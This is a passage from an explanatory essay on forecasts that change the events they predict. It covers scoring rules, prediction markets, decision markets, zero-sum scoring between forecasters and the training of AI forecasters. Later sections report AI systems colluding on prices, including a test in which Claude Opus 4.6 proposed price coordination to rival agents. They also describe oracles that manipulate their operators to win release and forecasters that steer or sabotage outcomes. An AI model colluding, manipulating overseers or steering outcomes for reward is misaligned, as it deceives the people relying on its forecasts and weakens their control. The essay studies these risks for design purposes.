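For yes-or-no questions, a designer can in principle make the error as small as they like by letting the stakes grow exponentially with the probability. But to keep the error within one point when the slope is 0.4, such a rule has to penalise a given misreport about 790 times as heavily at a probability of two thirds as at one half. The penalty at 75% is about 485 million times the penalty at 25%, so a small misreport that cost the forecaster one cent at 25% would cost nearly $5 million at 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly tight guarantee needs very uneven stakes. They add that an AI model trained this way might be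 much worse at forecasting probabilities where the stakes are low.

The exponential rule also favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. A designer using it for the bank would need to set it up to favour 10%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, however high its stakes, can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given maximum slope. When that slope is small, the best possible guarantee still allows an error at least proportional to it. This applies, for example, to a question about whether a bank will survive, fail or merge with a rival. Splitting that question into three yes-or-no questions for the same forecaster doesn't help if the answers have to add up to 100%, because the three payments together form a proper scoring rule for the original question.

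To estimate the typical size of these errors, the same researchers generated 1,000 random linear response functions for questions with five outcomes. They abandoned 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100 under the Brier score, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases the distance was above 0.138, equivalent to moving nearly ten points.

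These functions were randomly generated, so the average is not an estimate for real newspapers or banks. But the simulation shows that large errors don't require a specially constructed example. It also suggests that the position of the fixed point matters at least as much as the strength of the response. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal chances.

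### Audits and repeated observations

The forecaster in the simpler bank example gains only 80 cents by exaggerating, but a modest penalty may not stop her. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that is more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from the true probability. In one version, the expected penalty grows with the square of that distance. If reporting 80% carried an expected penalty of $3.20, her best report would fall to 64%.

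However high the penalty, the forecast would never fall all the way to 60%. Chan proves that this is true of every strictly proper scoring rule unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. This is because a tiny exaggeration brings a gain proportional to its size, while the expected penalty is proportional to its square. The climate scientist in the previous section kept exaggerating for the same reason.

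Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying entirely on the audit. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from changing the outcome and does best by reporting the true probability. This works if the auditor can detect any departure from that probability, but an auditor who can do that would have little need for the forecast. It may be more realistic to inspect documents, which might show that a financial institution's internal estimate differs from the one it published. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm.

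The audit can also count a misleading forecast as honest. It compares the forecast with the probability before publication, which may not be a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate once published. In another of Chan's models, a candidate's supporters stay at home when a forecast makes victory look safe. If the candidate starts with an 80% chance and the forecaster publishes 80%, the chance falls to about 69%, but the forecast still passes the audit.

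Forecasters in this election model understate the leading candidate's chance. When Chan calculated their best forecasts with the audit penalty included, the forecasts were further from the original probability under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score. When the outcome instead moved towards the forecast, as in the bank example, no rule kept forecasts closest to the original probability for every value of that probability. A designer who doesn't know how readers will respond therefore can't be sure which scoring rule is safer.

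One of two other approaches Boeken and colleagues offer is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an outbreak with social distancing and the chance without it. If the published forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision whether to require distancing, publishing it changes neither probability, so an accurate answer exists. The forecaster may still distort the answers to influence the decision, which the next section discusses.

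The other is to remove the reward for predictability from the score. Under the Brier score, that reward comes from the charge for uncertainty, q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. With enough outcomes under the same forecast, an operator can estimate this charge and subtract it. If the event happens in a share s of n cases, the remaining charge is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Suppose a navigation app forecasts an 80% chance of congestion on a road each evening for 50 evenings, and drivers respond so that the road is congested on 34 of them, or 68%. The charge is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, 0.0144, minus a correction for sampling noise, 0.0044, which gives 0.0100. If the app forecasts 60% and the road is congested on 30 evenings, the gap is zero and the charge is −0.0049. On average, the correction cancels the sampling noise in the squared gap,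 so the expected charge is zero for a fixed point (a forecast that matches the probability it produces) and positive for an inaccurate forecast.

This method needs at least two comparable cases, so it can't score a forecast about whether one particular bank will fail this week. It also needs drivers to keep responding in the same way. Even with enough cases, all fixed points receive the same penalty, so the forecaster has no reason to steer towards a bad one or away from it.

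### Many small traders and one large trader

A market price can also change the event it forecasts, but a trader with little money barely affects the price, and so gains almost nothing by trying to use it to change the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues study a simple market in which each trader submits one forecast and receives a proper score for it, and the price is the average forecast weighted by each trader's money. They prove an upper bound on a trader's error that shrinks in proportion to the trader's share of the money.

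The table applies their model to the simpler bank, with a fixed point at 60% and a slope of 0.4. The traders receive Brier scores.

| Who trades | Market price | Chance of a run once people see the price |
|---|---|---|
| One trader | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Two equal traders | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| Ten equal traders | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| 100 equal traders | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| One trader with 80% of the money, many small traders with the rest | 68.4% | 63.4% |

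Even two equal traders reduce the error from 12 points to three. In the last row, the small traders all correctly forecast 63.4%, but they don't have enough money to correct the price. A reader would do better to use their forecasts than the price, at least until so many readers do this that the forecasts start to change the event.

Having many small traders doesn't prevent an accurate price from making a disaster likely. If the bank has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, and everyone expects the price to be 90%, a small trader who forecasts 10% will lose money. The model also assumes that everyone knows the response function and trades only once, at the same time, so it can't show how a real market would move from one fixed point to another.

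Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from markets that strictly limit how much each trader can bet. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PredictIt, where the limit was $3,500 per market in 2025. By contrast, one French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds. The record of accuracy may not carry over to markets where one person can bet that much.

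### Experiments on false prices

If other traders correct a false price within minutes, readers have little time to act on it. Traders at racetracks seem to correct prices that quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi describe a 1998 experiment in which Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

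Prices corrected much more slowly in their own experiment on Manifold. The average gap between the markets whose prices they raised and those whose prices they lowered began at ten points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Moving a price by five points cost no more than about $2, because they excluded any market where it would have cost more. But the markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet.

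Within a week, traders reversed 47% of the price change on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% on other questions. They reversed 33% in markets with more than the median number of traders, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. Neither difference quite reaches significance at the conventional 5% level (p = 0.096 and p = 0.056), but both fit Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which traders learn less from the price when they have another source of probabilities, and a larger group of traders has more money to reverse the change.

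Rasooly and Rozzi's follow-up covered 110 markets and used a currency convertible to dollars. The average trade cost $15.72 and moved the price by four points. Traders again reversed part of the change, perhaps faster than before, but prices in the raised group were still higher on all six days with complete data. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could trade repeatedly in the same market and vary the size of the trades.

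Smart and colleagues find more resistance in a simulation. They put 100 well-informed traders in a market with one large trader who always overestimated the probability by about ten points. The large trader needed about 40% of all the money, or 67 times as much as the average trader, to cause a meaningful error. In their simplified equations, the lasting error in the price is

large trader's share of the money × large trader's error,

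so a trader with 40% of the money and a ten-point error moves the price by four points. The well-informed traders profited from betting against the large one.

The two studies' results differ mainly because of what the other traders know. In the simulation, everyone receives a fairly good private signal of the truth in every round, while many Manifold traders probably had little to go on except the price. When Smart and colleagues had traders copy the price, moderate copying made little difference, but the price oscillated and recovered more slowly when traders ignored their own information completely. A market full of AI forecasters that mostly copy market prices could have the same weakness.

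Neither study let the price change the event, but that effect can be added. Suppose the event has a 60% chance of happening when the price is 60%, the fixed point, and that chance rises by 0.4 points for each point added to the price. A trader with 40% of the money who bets as if the chance were 70% would then hold the price at about 65.3%, compared with 64% if the price had no effect on the event, and raise the true chance to about 62.1%. The informed traders would bet according to this higher chance, so they would push the price down less.

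### Traders with outside interests

Someone who will profit from readers' reactions may be willing to lose money in the market. Chen, Gao and colleagues study a trader, Alice, who benefits outside the market if a decision-maker sees a high price. Another trader, Bob, trades after her and tries to infer what she knows. The researchers find that in many cases the market can still reveal everything Alice knows, provided Bob is certain about her outside interest.

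Suppose the market uses a logarithmic scoring rule with b = $1,000. Alice's private information makes the chance of success either 40% or 60%, and she gains $100 outside the market if Bob believes it is 60%. If the chance is 40%, moving the price to 60% costs her an average of $81 compared with trading honestly, so bluffing pays and Bob can't trust a price of 60%. Moving the price to just over 62% would cost her slightly more than the $100 she would gain from the bluff.

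If Alice really has good news, she can therefore prove it by moving the price to just over 62%, which costs her only about $1. Bob understands why she overshot and can move the price back to 60%, or adjust it for his own information.

This fails when Bob doesn't know whether Alice has an outside interest and the possible interest is large. Bob can't tell honest optimism from a bluff, so the price loses some of Alice's information. An operator should therefore require traders to disclose any stake they have in decisions that the market will inform. For an AI trader, that includes its owner's stake. The requirement won't stop a trader from lying about a stake, but it gives the operator a clear reason to withhold that trader's winnings.

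### What an operator can publish

The simplest protection is to withhold the forecast until the event is over. This suits a tournament meant only to find out who forecasts well. It is less useful to a bank supervisor who needs the forecast to act, and whose action is then part of the response function. In a market, the operator can hide the price from the public but not from the traders. A later section covers counterfactual oracles, AI systems whose developers score them only when nobody reads the answer.

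Delaying publication, or asking only about the near future, can leave readers too little time to change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short horizons because new public health measures would hardly affect cases within them. Depositors can empty a bank much faster than such measures can change case counts. An operator can also publish a week's average price instead of the latest one, so that pushing the price for an hour has little effect. Averaging would not have helped much against the changes on Manifold, because three quarters of the average gap remained after a week.

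Publishing a range can backfire. Suppose the newspaper in the simpler bank example publishes only which of five 20-point ranges contains the forecast, and depositors react to the midpoint. A forecaster scored on her exact number would report 80%, the minimum for the "80% to 100%" range. The chance of a run would then be 72%, which is outside the published range and higher than if the newspaper had published the exact forecast. With three equal ranges, she would report 69%, the newspaper would publish "67% to 100%", and the forecast would be accurate. A wide range removes the reason to exaggerate within it, but the forecaster still gains from choosing the range that makes the outcome most predictable.

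The remaining option is to publish the response function. The forecaster would explain that 10%, 60% and 90% could all be accurate forecasts of a run, depending on what depositors come to believe, rather than announcing only 90%. Somebody accountable can then choose which forecast to publish, or readers can see that the danger comes largely from their own reactions. This option is the most informative but also the hardest to score, because after the newspaper publishes 10%, nobody finds out what would have happened at 90%.

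Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether a forecast is a fixed point is much easier than checking whether it is the best one available, because the second check requires knowing the response to every possible forecast. A navigation company can estimate its response function from thousands of evenings of traffic. For a rare event such as a bank run, any published response function will be mostly guesswork, and publishing it could frighten depositors.

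An operator may do better to weaken people's response to the forecast. In the simpler bank example, lowering the slope from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the forecaster's error from 12 points to less than three. A credible deposit guarantee could weaken the response, because depositors who expect to get their money back have much less reason to act on the forecast.

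## Asking what would happen under each choice, and making forecasters compete

Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Rubi Hudson uses this example in *Joint Scoring Rules* to show how a forecast can defeat its own purpose. As with the outbreak forecasts that trigger social distancing, every possible forecast is wrong. A forecaster who cares only about the Brier score does best by forecasting exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger extra care, which leaves the patient with a 90% risk of dying.

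The hospital could ask for two conditional forecasts instead, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. Both can be accurate, but the hospital can score only one of them, since each patient either gets the care or doesn't. Suppose an honest forecaster says 20% with the care and 90% without it. The hospital provides the care, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The forecaster isn't penalized for the lie, because nobody finds out what the care would have done.

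### Why a lone forecaster prefers the predictable choice

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in their 2010 paper *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. Their example has two actions, such as hiring developer A or developer B for a software project. A has a 50% chance of finishing on time and B has a 25% chance. The manager asks a forecaster for both probabilities, hires the developer with the higher reported probability, and pays the forecaster according to the logarithmic score of the forecast for that developer.

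If the forecaster is honest, the manager hires A and the expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If the forecaster says that A has only a 20% chance, the manager hires B. The forecast for B was honest, so the expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

With stakes of $1,000, the forecaster gains $131 by getting the manager a developer who is half as likely to finish on time.

Other scoring rules don't help if they treat "on time" and "late" alike. Every strictly proper rule of this kind gives its lowest expected score when the chance is 50%, so the forecaster always prefers B. Othman and Sandholm prove more generally that if the principal always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will honestly identify the best action.

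Traders can steer choices too. In a decision market, which Hanson proposed, the manager opens a separate prediction market for each developer, hires the one whose market has the higher price, and cancels all trades in the other market. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give an example in which the market puts A at 60% and B at 80%, while a trader knows that the true chances are 70% and 80%. The trader can profit only by raising A's price to 70%, and only if the manager hires A. Under a logarithmic market scoring rule with b = $1,000, the expected profit is about $22. So the trader also pushes B's price below 70%. The manager then hires A, the worse developer, and cancels the trades on B, so the trader loses nothing by having moved B's price.

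A lone forecaster favours the action that is easiest to predict, whereas this trader favours the action whose price was most wrong.

### Choosing at random

The manager can remove both incentives by sometimes hiring the developer who looks worse. In the method that Chen and colleagues propose, the manager gives every action some chance and adjusts the payment for how likely the chosen action was:

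payment = score for the action taken / probability of taking it.

If the manager hires B only 1% of the time, the score for the forecast about B is multiplied by 100 when B is hired. On average, both forecasts therefore count equally, whichever developer the manager favours. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest forecaster now has an expected score of −0.693 for A and −0.562 for B, a total of −1.255. Reporting 20% for A lowers the total to −1.479.

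Chen and colleagues also prove that a market can reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. If the manager will never hire B, two forecasts that differ only about B earn the same payment, so the forecaster gains nothing by giving the honest one.

This becomes expensive when one of the actions is terrible. Suppose a third option is to rewrite the whole program, which would cost the company $10 million. The table is calculated for a market that opens at 50% and uses a logarithmic market scoring rule with b = $1,000.

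| Chance of ordering the rewrite | Average loss from the rewrite | Most the company could owe forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $6,931 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $69,315 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $693,147 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $6,931,472 |

The company also has to convince forecasters that it would order the rewrite if the random draw selected it. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action. If forecasters know that the company would back out, they can freely lie about the rewrite. They can also make a good option sound so terrible that the company will never test it.

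The larger payments also make outcome manipulation more profitable. Suppose a trader moves B's price from 50% to 25%, and the manager then hires B, which had a 1% chance of happening. The trader receives $40,547 if B is late and pays $69,315 if B is on time. Delaying the project enough to lower B's chance of being on time by ten percentage points is worth about $11,000 to the trader, compared with $110 if the manager hadn't scaled up the payments.

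### Paying the forecaster a share of the result

Another solution is to pay the forecaster according to how well the project turns out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action to a principal and forecasts its result. They show that if a payment rule never rewards a bad recommendation, it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Each share pays in proportion to how much the principal values the result.

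Suppose each share pays $1 if the project finishes on time and nothing if it is late. The company offers 1,000 shares at prices that rise steadily from zero to $1. An expert who gives A a 50% chance of finishing on time would buy 500 shares if she recommended A, because the next one would cost more than the 50 cents she expects it to pay. The 500 shares cost $125 and she expects them to pay $250, for a profit of $125. If she recommended B, which she gives a 25% chance, she would buy 250 shares and expect a profit of only $31.25, so she recommends A. The manager can work out her estimate of A's chance from the number of shares she buys. Like the bonuses against harmful acts, the shares also give her a reason to help the project succeed.

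Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and that action's expected utility. If the rule also rewarded accuracy about anything else in the result, the forecaster would again prefer predictable actions. For example, suppose the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast scores 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

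If there are several experts, the principal also has to stop them from short-selling, which means holding a position that pays when the project does badly. Ordinary decision markets allow short-selling.

As with the earlier bonuses, the principal has to value outcomes, but here only the one that occurs. A city choosing a flood barrier would still have to combine lives, homes and money into one number. *Joint Scoring Rules* also points out that an outcome might change the principal's values or ability to report them. An AI that receives shares could gain by persuading the city that a bad result was good.

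A manager who also wants detailed probabilities can use two forecasters. The first receives shares for recommending a developer. After the manager has chosen a developer, the second predicts how that developer will do and is scored with a proper scoring rule. The second forecaster can't influence the choice because the manager has already made it.

### Making the scores add up to zero

Hudson's solution needs at least two forecasters, but the manager doesn't have to put a value on outcomes or risk a terrible one. After the manager acts, each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, Priya and Tom,

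Priya's payment = Priya's score − Tom's score,

and Tom's payment is the same amount with the opposite sign. For each developer, the manager believes the more optimistic forecast, then hires whoever looks better.

Steering the manager towards a predictable developer no longer helps, because it raises both scores equally. The table uses Othman and Sandholm's example again and assumes that Priya and Tom both know the true chances, 50% for A and 25% for B. They report honestly except where noted.

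| False forecasts | Developer hired | Priya's expected payment | Tom's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0 | 0 |
| Priya says 20% for A | A | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both say 20% for A | B | 0 | 0 |
| Priya says 60% for B | B | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| Both say 60% for B | B | 0 | 0 |

When both forecasters give A a 20% chance, either can gain 0.223 by switching to the truth, because the manager will believe the more optimistic forecast and hire A. When both exaggerate B's chance, either can gain 0.253 by correcting their forecast. The manager still believes the exaggerated forecast and hires B, but the honest forecaster now has the better score.

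Hudson's proof generalises this. In an equilibrium, neither forecaster can gain by changing only their own forecasts. Both then expect a payment of zero, since either could get zero by copying the other. But if false forecasts lead to the wrong choice, one of the forecasters can earn more than zero by correcting them. So in every equilibrium the manager takes the best action and has an honest forecast of its result. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

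If there are only two forecasters, a manager who worries that believing the optimist is reckless can average their forecasts instead. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others. The December 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging still works if groups of forecasters can cooperate to expose a lie.

The guarantee doesn't cover forecasts about the developer the manager turns down. Priya could say that B has a 10% chance and lose nothing. If she said less than about 8%, Tom could profit by claiming just over 50%. The manager would then hire B, and Tom's forecast would be wrong, but less wrong than Priya's. To get honest forecasts for several options, the manager can choose at random among them, as in Chen and colleagues' method, but leave out any that are too dangerous to try.

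A principal can also search a long list of options by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options. The options need to be specific, because the forecast might still influence any detail they leave out. For example, "Hire developer A" doesn't specify how closely the manager will supervise A.

### Hudson's training experiments

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulated setting with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A separate network with random settings supplied the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences combined the forecasts optimistically, then chose an action at random, with a higher chance of choosing those that looked better. Hudson deliberately let the forecasting models learn from how their forecasts affected this choice.

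Models with an ordinary score learned to steer the principal toward predictable actions, and so became the most accurate about whichever action it took. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the principal's results both kept rising. The differences were statistically significant.

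Hudson tried two kinds of opponent. One was a frozen copy of the model that made identical forecasts. The other was the same model with different connections randomly switched off, so that the two forecasts differed slightly. Both prevented steering about equally well.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training with slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than the simpler method of stopping the model from learning through its effect on the principal's choice. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as the simpler method, and the two change the model in nearly the same way. A developer who controls the whole training process may therefore get much of the benefit without a second forecaster.

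The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added more forecasters. But the principal always chose with some randomness, so the experiments did not test the case the main theorem covers, where the principal always takes the action that looks best. The forecasters also could not act to influence the outcome.

### When one forecaster knows more

The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose Tom mistakenly believes B has a 5% chance, while Priya knows the chance is 25%. If both report what they believe, the manager hires A and each expects to gain nothing. If Priya instead claims B has a 51% chance, the manager hires B. Her expected score is then −0.703 and Tom's is −0.787, so at $1,000 per point she expects to gain $84 by steering the manager to the worse developer.

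Averaging makes this easier. Priya can report a 0% chance for A, which halves A's average to 25%, and a 46% chance for B, which brings B's average to 25.5%. The manager hires B, and Priya expects $131. Her extreme claim about A costs her nothing because the manager never scores it.

Small differences in knowledge may do no harm. If Tom had put B at 10%, Priya could not have profited under the optimistic rule. But pairing a strong forecaster with a weak one gives the strong one a reason to steer the principal towards the choices the weak one misjudges most.

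### Acting after the forecasts are in

Hudson's proof also assumes that the chances of each outcome under each action are fixed. If Priya can sabotage A's work, she can forecast a 1% chance that A finishes on time while Tom honestly says 50%. The manager believes Tom and hires A. Priya then makes A finish late, and with stakes of $1,000, Tom pays her $683. The zero-sum rule stops her from profiting by steering the hiring decision, but it doesn't stop her from profiting by sabotaging the project afterwards.

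If Priya and Tom submit identical forecasts, neither gains from changing the result, because both scores change equally. This makes the arrangement safer than an ordinary proper score. But once they disagree, they have opposite interests, like the traders in Ottaviani and Sørensen's office market. If Priya forecasts 60% for A and Tom forecasts 50%, her payment is $405 higher when A is on time than when it is late. She has the same incentive as someone holding 405 contracts that each pay $1 if A is on time, while Tom has an equally strong incentive to make A late.

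The company could add a bonus for finishing on time. But if there were many possible outcomes, it would have to put a value on each, and doing so would lose much of the advantage that zero-sum scoring has over selling shares.

### Whether the forecasters would cooperate

Priya and Tom can't raise their combined payment by cooperating, because it is always zero. They could cooperate for some other reason, such as wanting B to get the job. If both say that A has a 20% chance, B gets the job and neither loses any money. Either could earn $223 by telling the truth, so the arrangement lasts only while both care more about B than about the money. Two copies of an AI model would probably have the same preferences.

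The best evidence about cooperation between AI agents comes from simulated markets. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) reviewed earlier experiments in which language models kept prices above the competitive level, divided markets between them or coordinated in auctions. They then tested what sustained these arrangements. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's later prices in the two markets. Only one of the nine pricing models that had instructions but no special training punished the cut.

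Two AI forecasters might keep repeating a shared lie, even if neither would be punished for breaking it, because neither ever tries the honest answer. Tran and Yu also trained a small model against a rival that copied its last price, and the model learned to keep prices near the monopoly level. When two copies of it then faced each other, neither cut its price, though either could have profited by doing so and the other would not have responded. Zero-sum scoring depends on somebody taking this kind of opportunity, but Tran and Yu found that their models learned only behaviour that they readily tried.

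Training copies of the same model against each other from the start worked better. Prices began far above the monopoly level and fell to about the competitive level within 50 rounds of training. This setup is closer to Hudson's method, though setting prices is a different task from forecasting and the model was tiny by current standards.

Larger models sometimes propose cooperation themselves. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". A designer should therefore stop competing forecasters from messaging each other, although copies of the same model could still make the same choice without communicating.

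Telling models that they face a copy of themselves has had mixed effects. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models chose how much to contribute to a common fund. Most models instructed to act for the group contributed less when told they were playing against themselves, while most instructed to be selfish contributed more. The difference was never more than four points. A designer can't tell from this whether forecasters would be more honest if they knew who their opponent was.

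### Whether copies make the same mistakes

Forecasters can also make the same mistake without cooperating. If Priya and Tom both believe that B has a 70% chance when the true chance is 25%, the manager hires B and both receive zero, so the payments don't reveal the mistake.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of one model are wrong together. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on questions with one true and one false answer, under a logarithmic market scoring rule. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean identical ones. The researchers estimated how many independent forecasters the group was worth with the formula

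N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters, and at this correlation no number of copies could be worth more than 1.43. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone. Adding copies, up to 40, made no clear difference.

Training on human preferences, in which developers teach a model to favour answers that people rate more highly, seems to be part of the cause. In one family of models, this step raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without hurting accuracy. Pairs of different models had an average correlation of 0.40. Begin and colleagues used small models and questions about common misconceptions, which may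 have made the errors more alike than they would be on ordinary forecasts.

Buying forecasts from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions. That figure probably overstates how many mistakes they share, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the result. If two forecasters both say 10% and the event happens, both are off by 90 points, even if neither made a mistake.

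*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.943 between the probabilities that seven models gave for 104 football matches. Good forecasters should agree to some extent, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that they made the same mistakes. But averaging all seven improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model, so the other six added very little.

Choosing models for their differences works better. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four of the models. Although Grok 4 was only third best alone, leaving it out hurt the team most because its forecasts differed more from the others'. Discussion also seems to need variety, since it improved accuracy in groups of different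 models but not in groups of copies of the same model, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

These findings create a problem for zero-sum scoring. Copies of one model come closest to having equal information, as the proof requires, but they are the least likely to notice each other's mistakes. Different models notice more mistakes, but their disagreements give them reasons to steer the choice and to act on the result. One compromise is to score two copies against each other and ask a different model for an unscored forecast that only the manager sees. This third model gains no score by steering the decision, but it isn't rewarded for accuracy either, so the manager should choose one with a good record. If it puts B at 25% when both copies put it at 70%, the manager has a reason to investigate before hiring anyone.

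## Building and testing an AI forecaster that does not steer events

A company can choose what to ask a human forecaster and what to pay for, but when it builds an AI forecaster, it also chooses how the AI learns. Some training methods reward the AI for influencing events much more than others do.

The oldest proposal for a safe AI forecaster is oracle AI, a system meant only to answer questions, without pursuing goals in the world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined several ways of controlling an oracle. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

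### Why answering a question is still a way of acting

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that an oracle cut off from everything except a screen can still affect the world through what people read on that screen. The newspaper's bank-run forecast is a mild example. In a more extreme one, the oracle uses its answer to trick or bribe its operators into giving it more control.

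Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately model a worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release and release brings the highest reward. An oracle that maximises its reward then gives such an answer, whatever the question. This assumption may be far too pessimistic about any existing system, but a design that is safe under it should also be safe with a less persuasive oracle.

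### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

It is less clear whether a system trained only to predict would ever choose its answers for their effects. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) started a long argument about this. In the story, a company builds a machine that learns to predict almost anything, and its staff disagree about what it will do. An intern notices that several different forecasts might each come true if people heard them, so the machine must somehow end up giving one of them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its answers to resemble past observations and doesn't compare strategies by their results. An economist likens it to a prediction market, where traders can profit by making surprising things happen. Demski didn't fully endorse any character's view.

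The blogger John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its picture of the world might include a box that makes accurate predictions, but it would have no special awareness that it was that box, much as people don't know how brains work just because they have one.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that machine learning tends to favour simple models, and that a model would be simpler if it stored its method of prediction once, and used it both to predict and to represent itself, than if it stored the method twice. Another commenter thought the training data mattered more. If the machine's predictions affected the data that later tested it, training would favour versions that found self-fulfilling answers. A machine that learned only from data it couldn't affect,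 and then stopped learning, probably wouldn't behave this way.

Maxwell later described, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, how self-fulfilling answers could arise without self-awareness. Suppose a predictor has learned that some other machine's forecasts always come true. When it predicts the future, it rules out any outcome in which that machine is wrong, and keeps revising until the machine's forecast and the events that follow agree. The same thing could happen with two predictors that see each other's forecasts, or with one predictor whose operators keep asking it the same question. Maxwell suggested asking the predictor what would happen if people ignored its forecast and those of every other such machine.

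Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, gave a stranger example in *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*. A system that predicts text might write that it is trapped in a computer and will suffer unless somebody feeds it zeros, because a long row of zeros is easy to predict. A commenter objected that ordinary training wouldn't teach this. If the system predicts "potatoes" and the next word is "corn", training makes "corn" more likely and never rewards the wrong guess for making later words easier to predict.

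Byrnes replied that the behaviour might still appear as a reasoning error. The system might correctly work out that one answer would lead to an unlikely consequence, and then wrongly lower its probability for the answer instead of raising it for the consequence. In the later post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes was less worried, expecting such errors to become rarer as a system learned to check its own reasoning.

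### How training rewards or avoids steering

Much of this dispute depends on training details that the story doesn't specify. The simpler bank example from the discussion of published forecasts shows how much those details matter. Each point added to that forecast raises the chance of a run by 0.4 points. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance of a run, is 60%, but a forecast of 80% has the best expected Brier score.

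Suppose the developer trains the forecaster by moving each forecast a tenth of the way towards what happened. A forecast of 70% produces a 64% chance of a run. After a run, the forecast rises to 73%, and after a quiet week it falls to 63%, so on average it drifts down to 69.4%. A forecast of 50% produces a 56% chance of a run and on average drifts up to 50.6%. The forecast stops drifting at 60%.

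Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain that this update treats the outcome as given. It asks which forecast would have been better for that outcome, and ignores the forecast's own part in producing it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because the calculation of how to improve the forecast stops before it reaches the outcome. Under the Brier score, the average push on the forecast is proportional to

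2 × (f(p) − p),

where f(p) is the chance of a run after the newspaper publishes a forecast of p. The push is zero only at a fixed point.

Now suppose the developer searches for the forecast that scores best. The push becomes

2 × (f(p) − p) + f′(p) × (2p − 1),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function, 0.4 for this bank. The second term is the gain from making the outcome more predictable. At 60% it pushes the forecast upwards, and the two terms cancel only at 80%.

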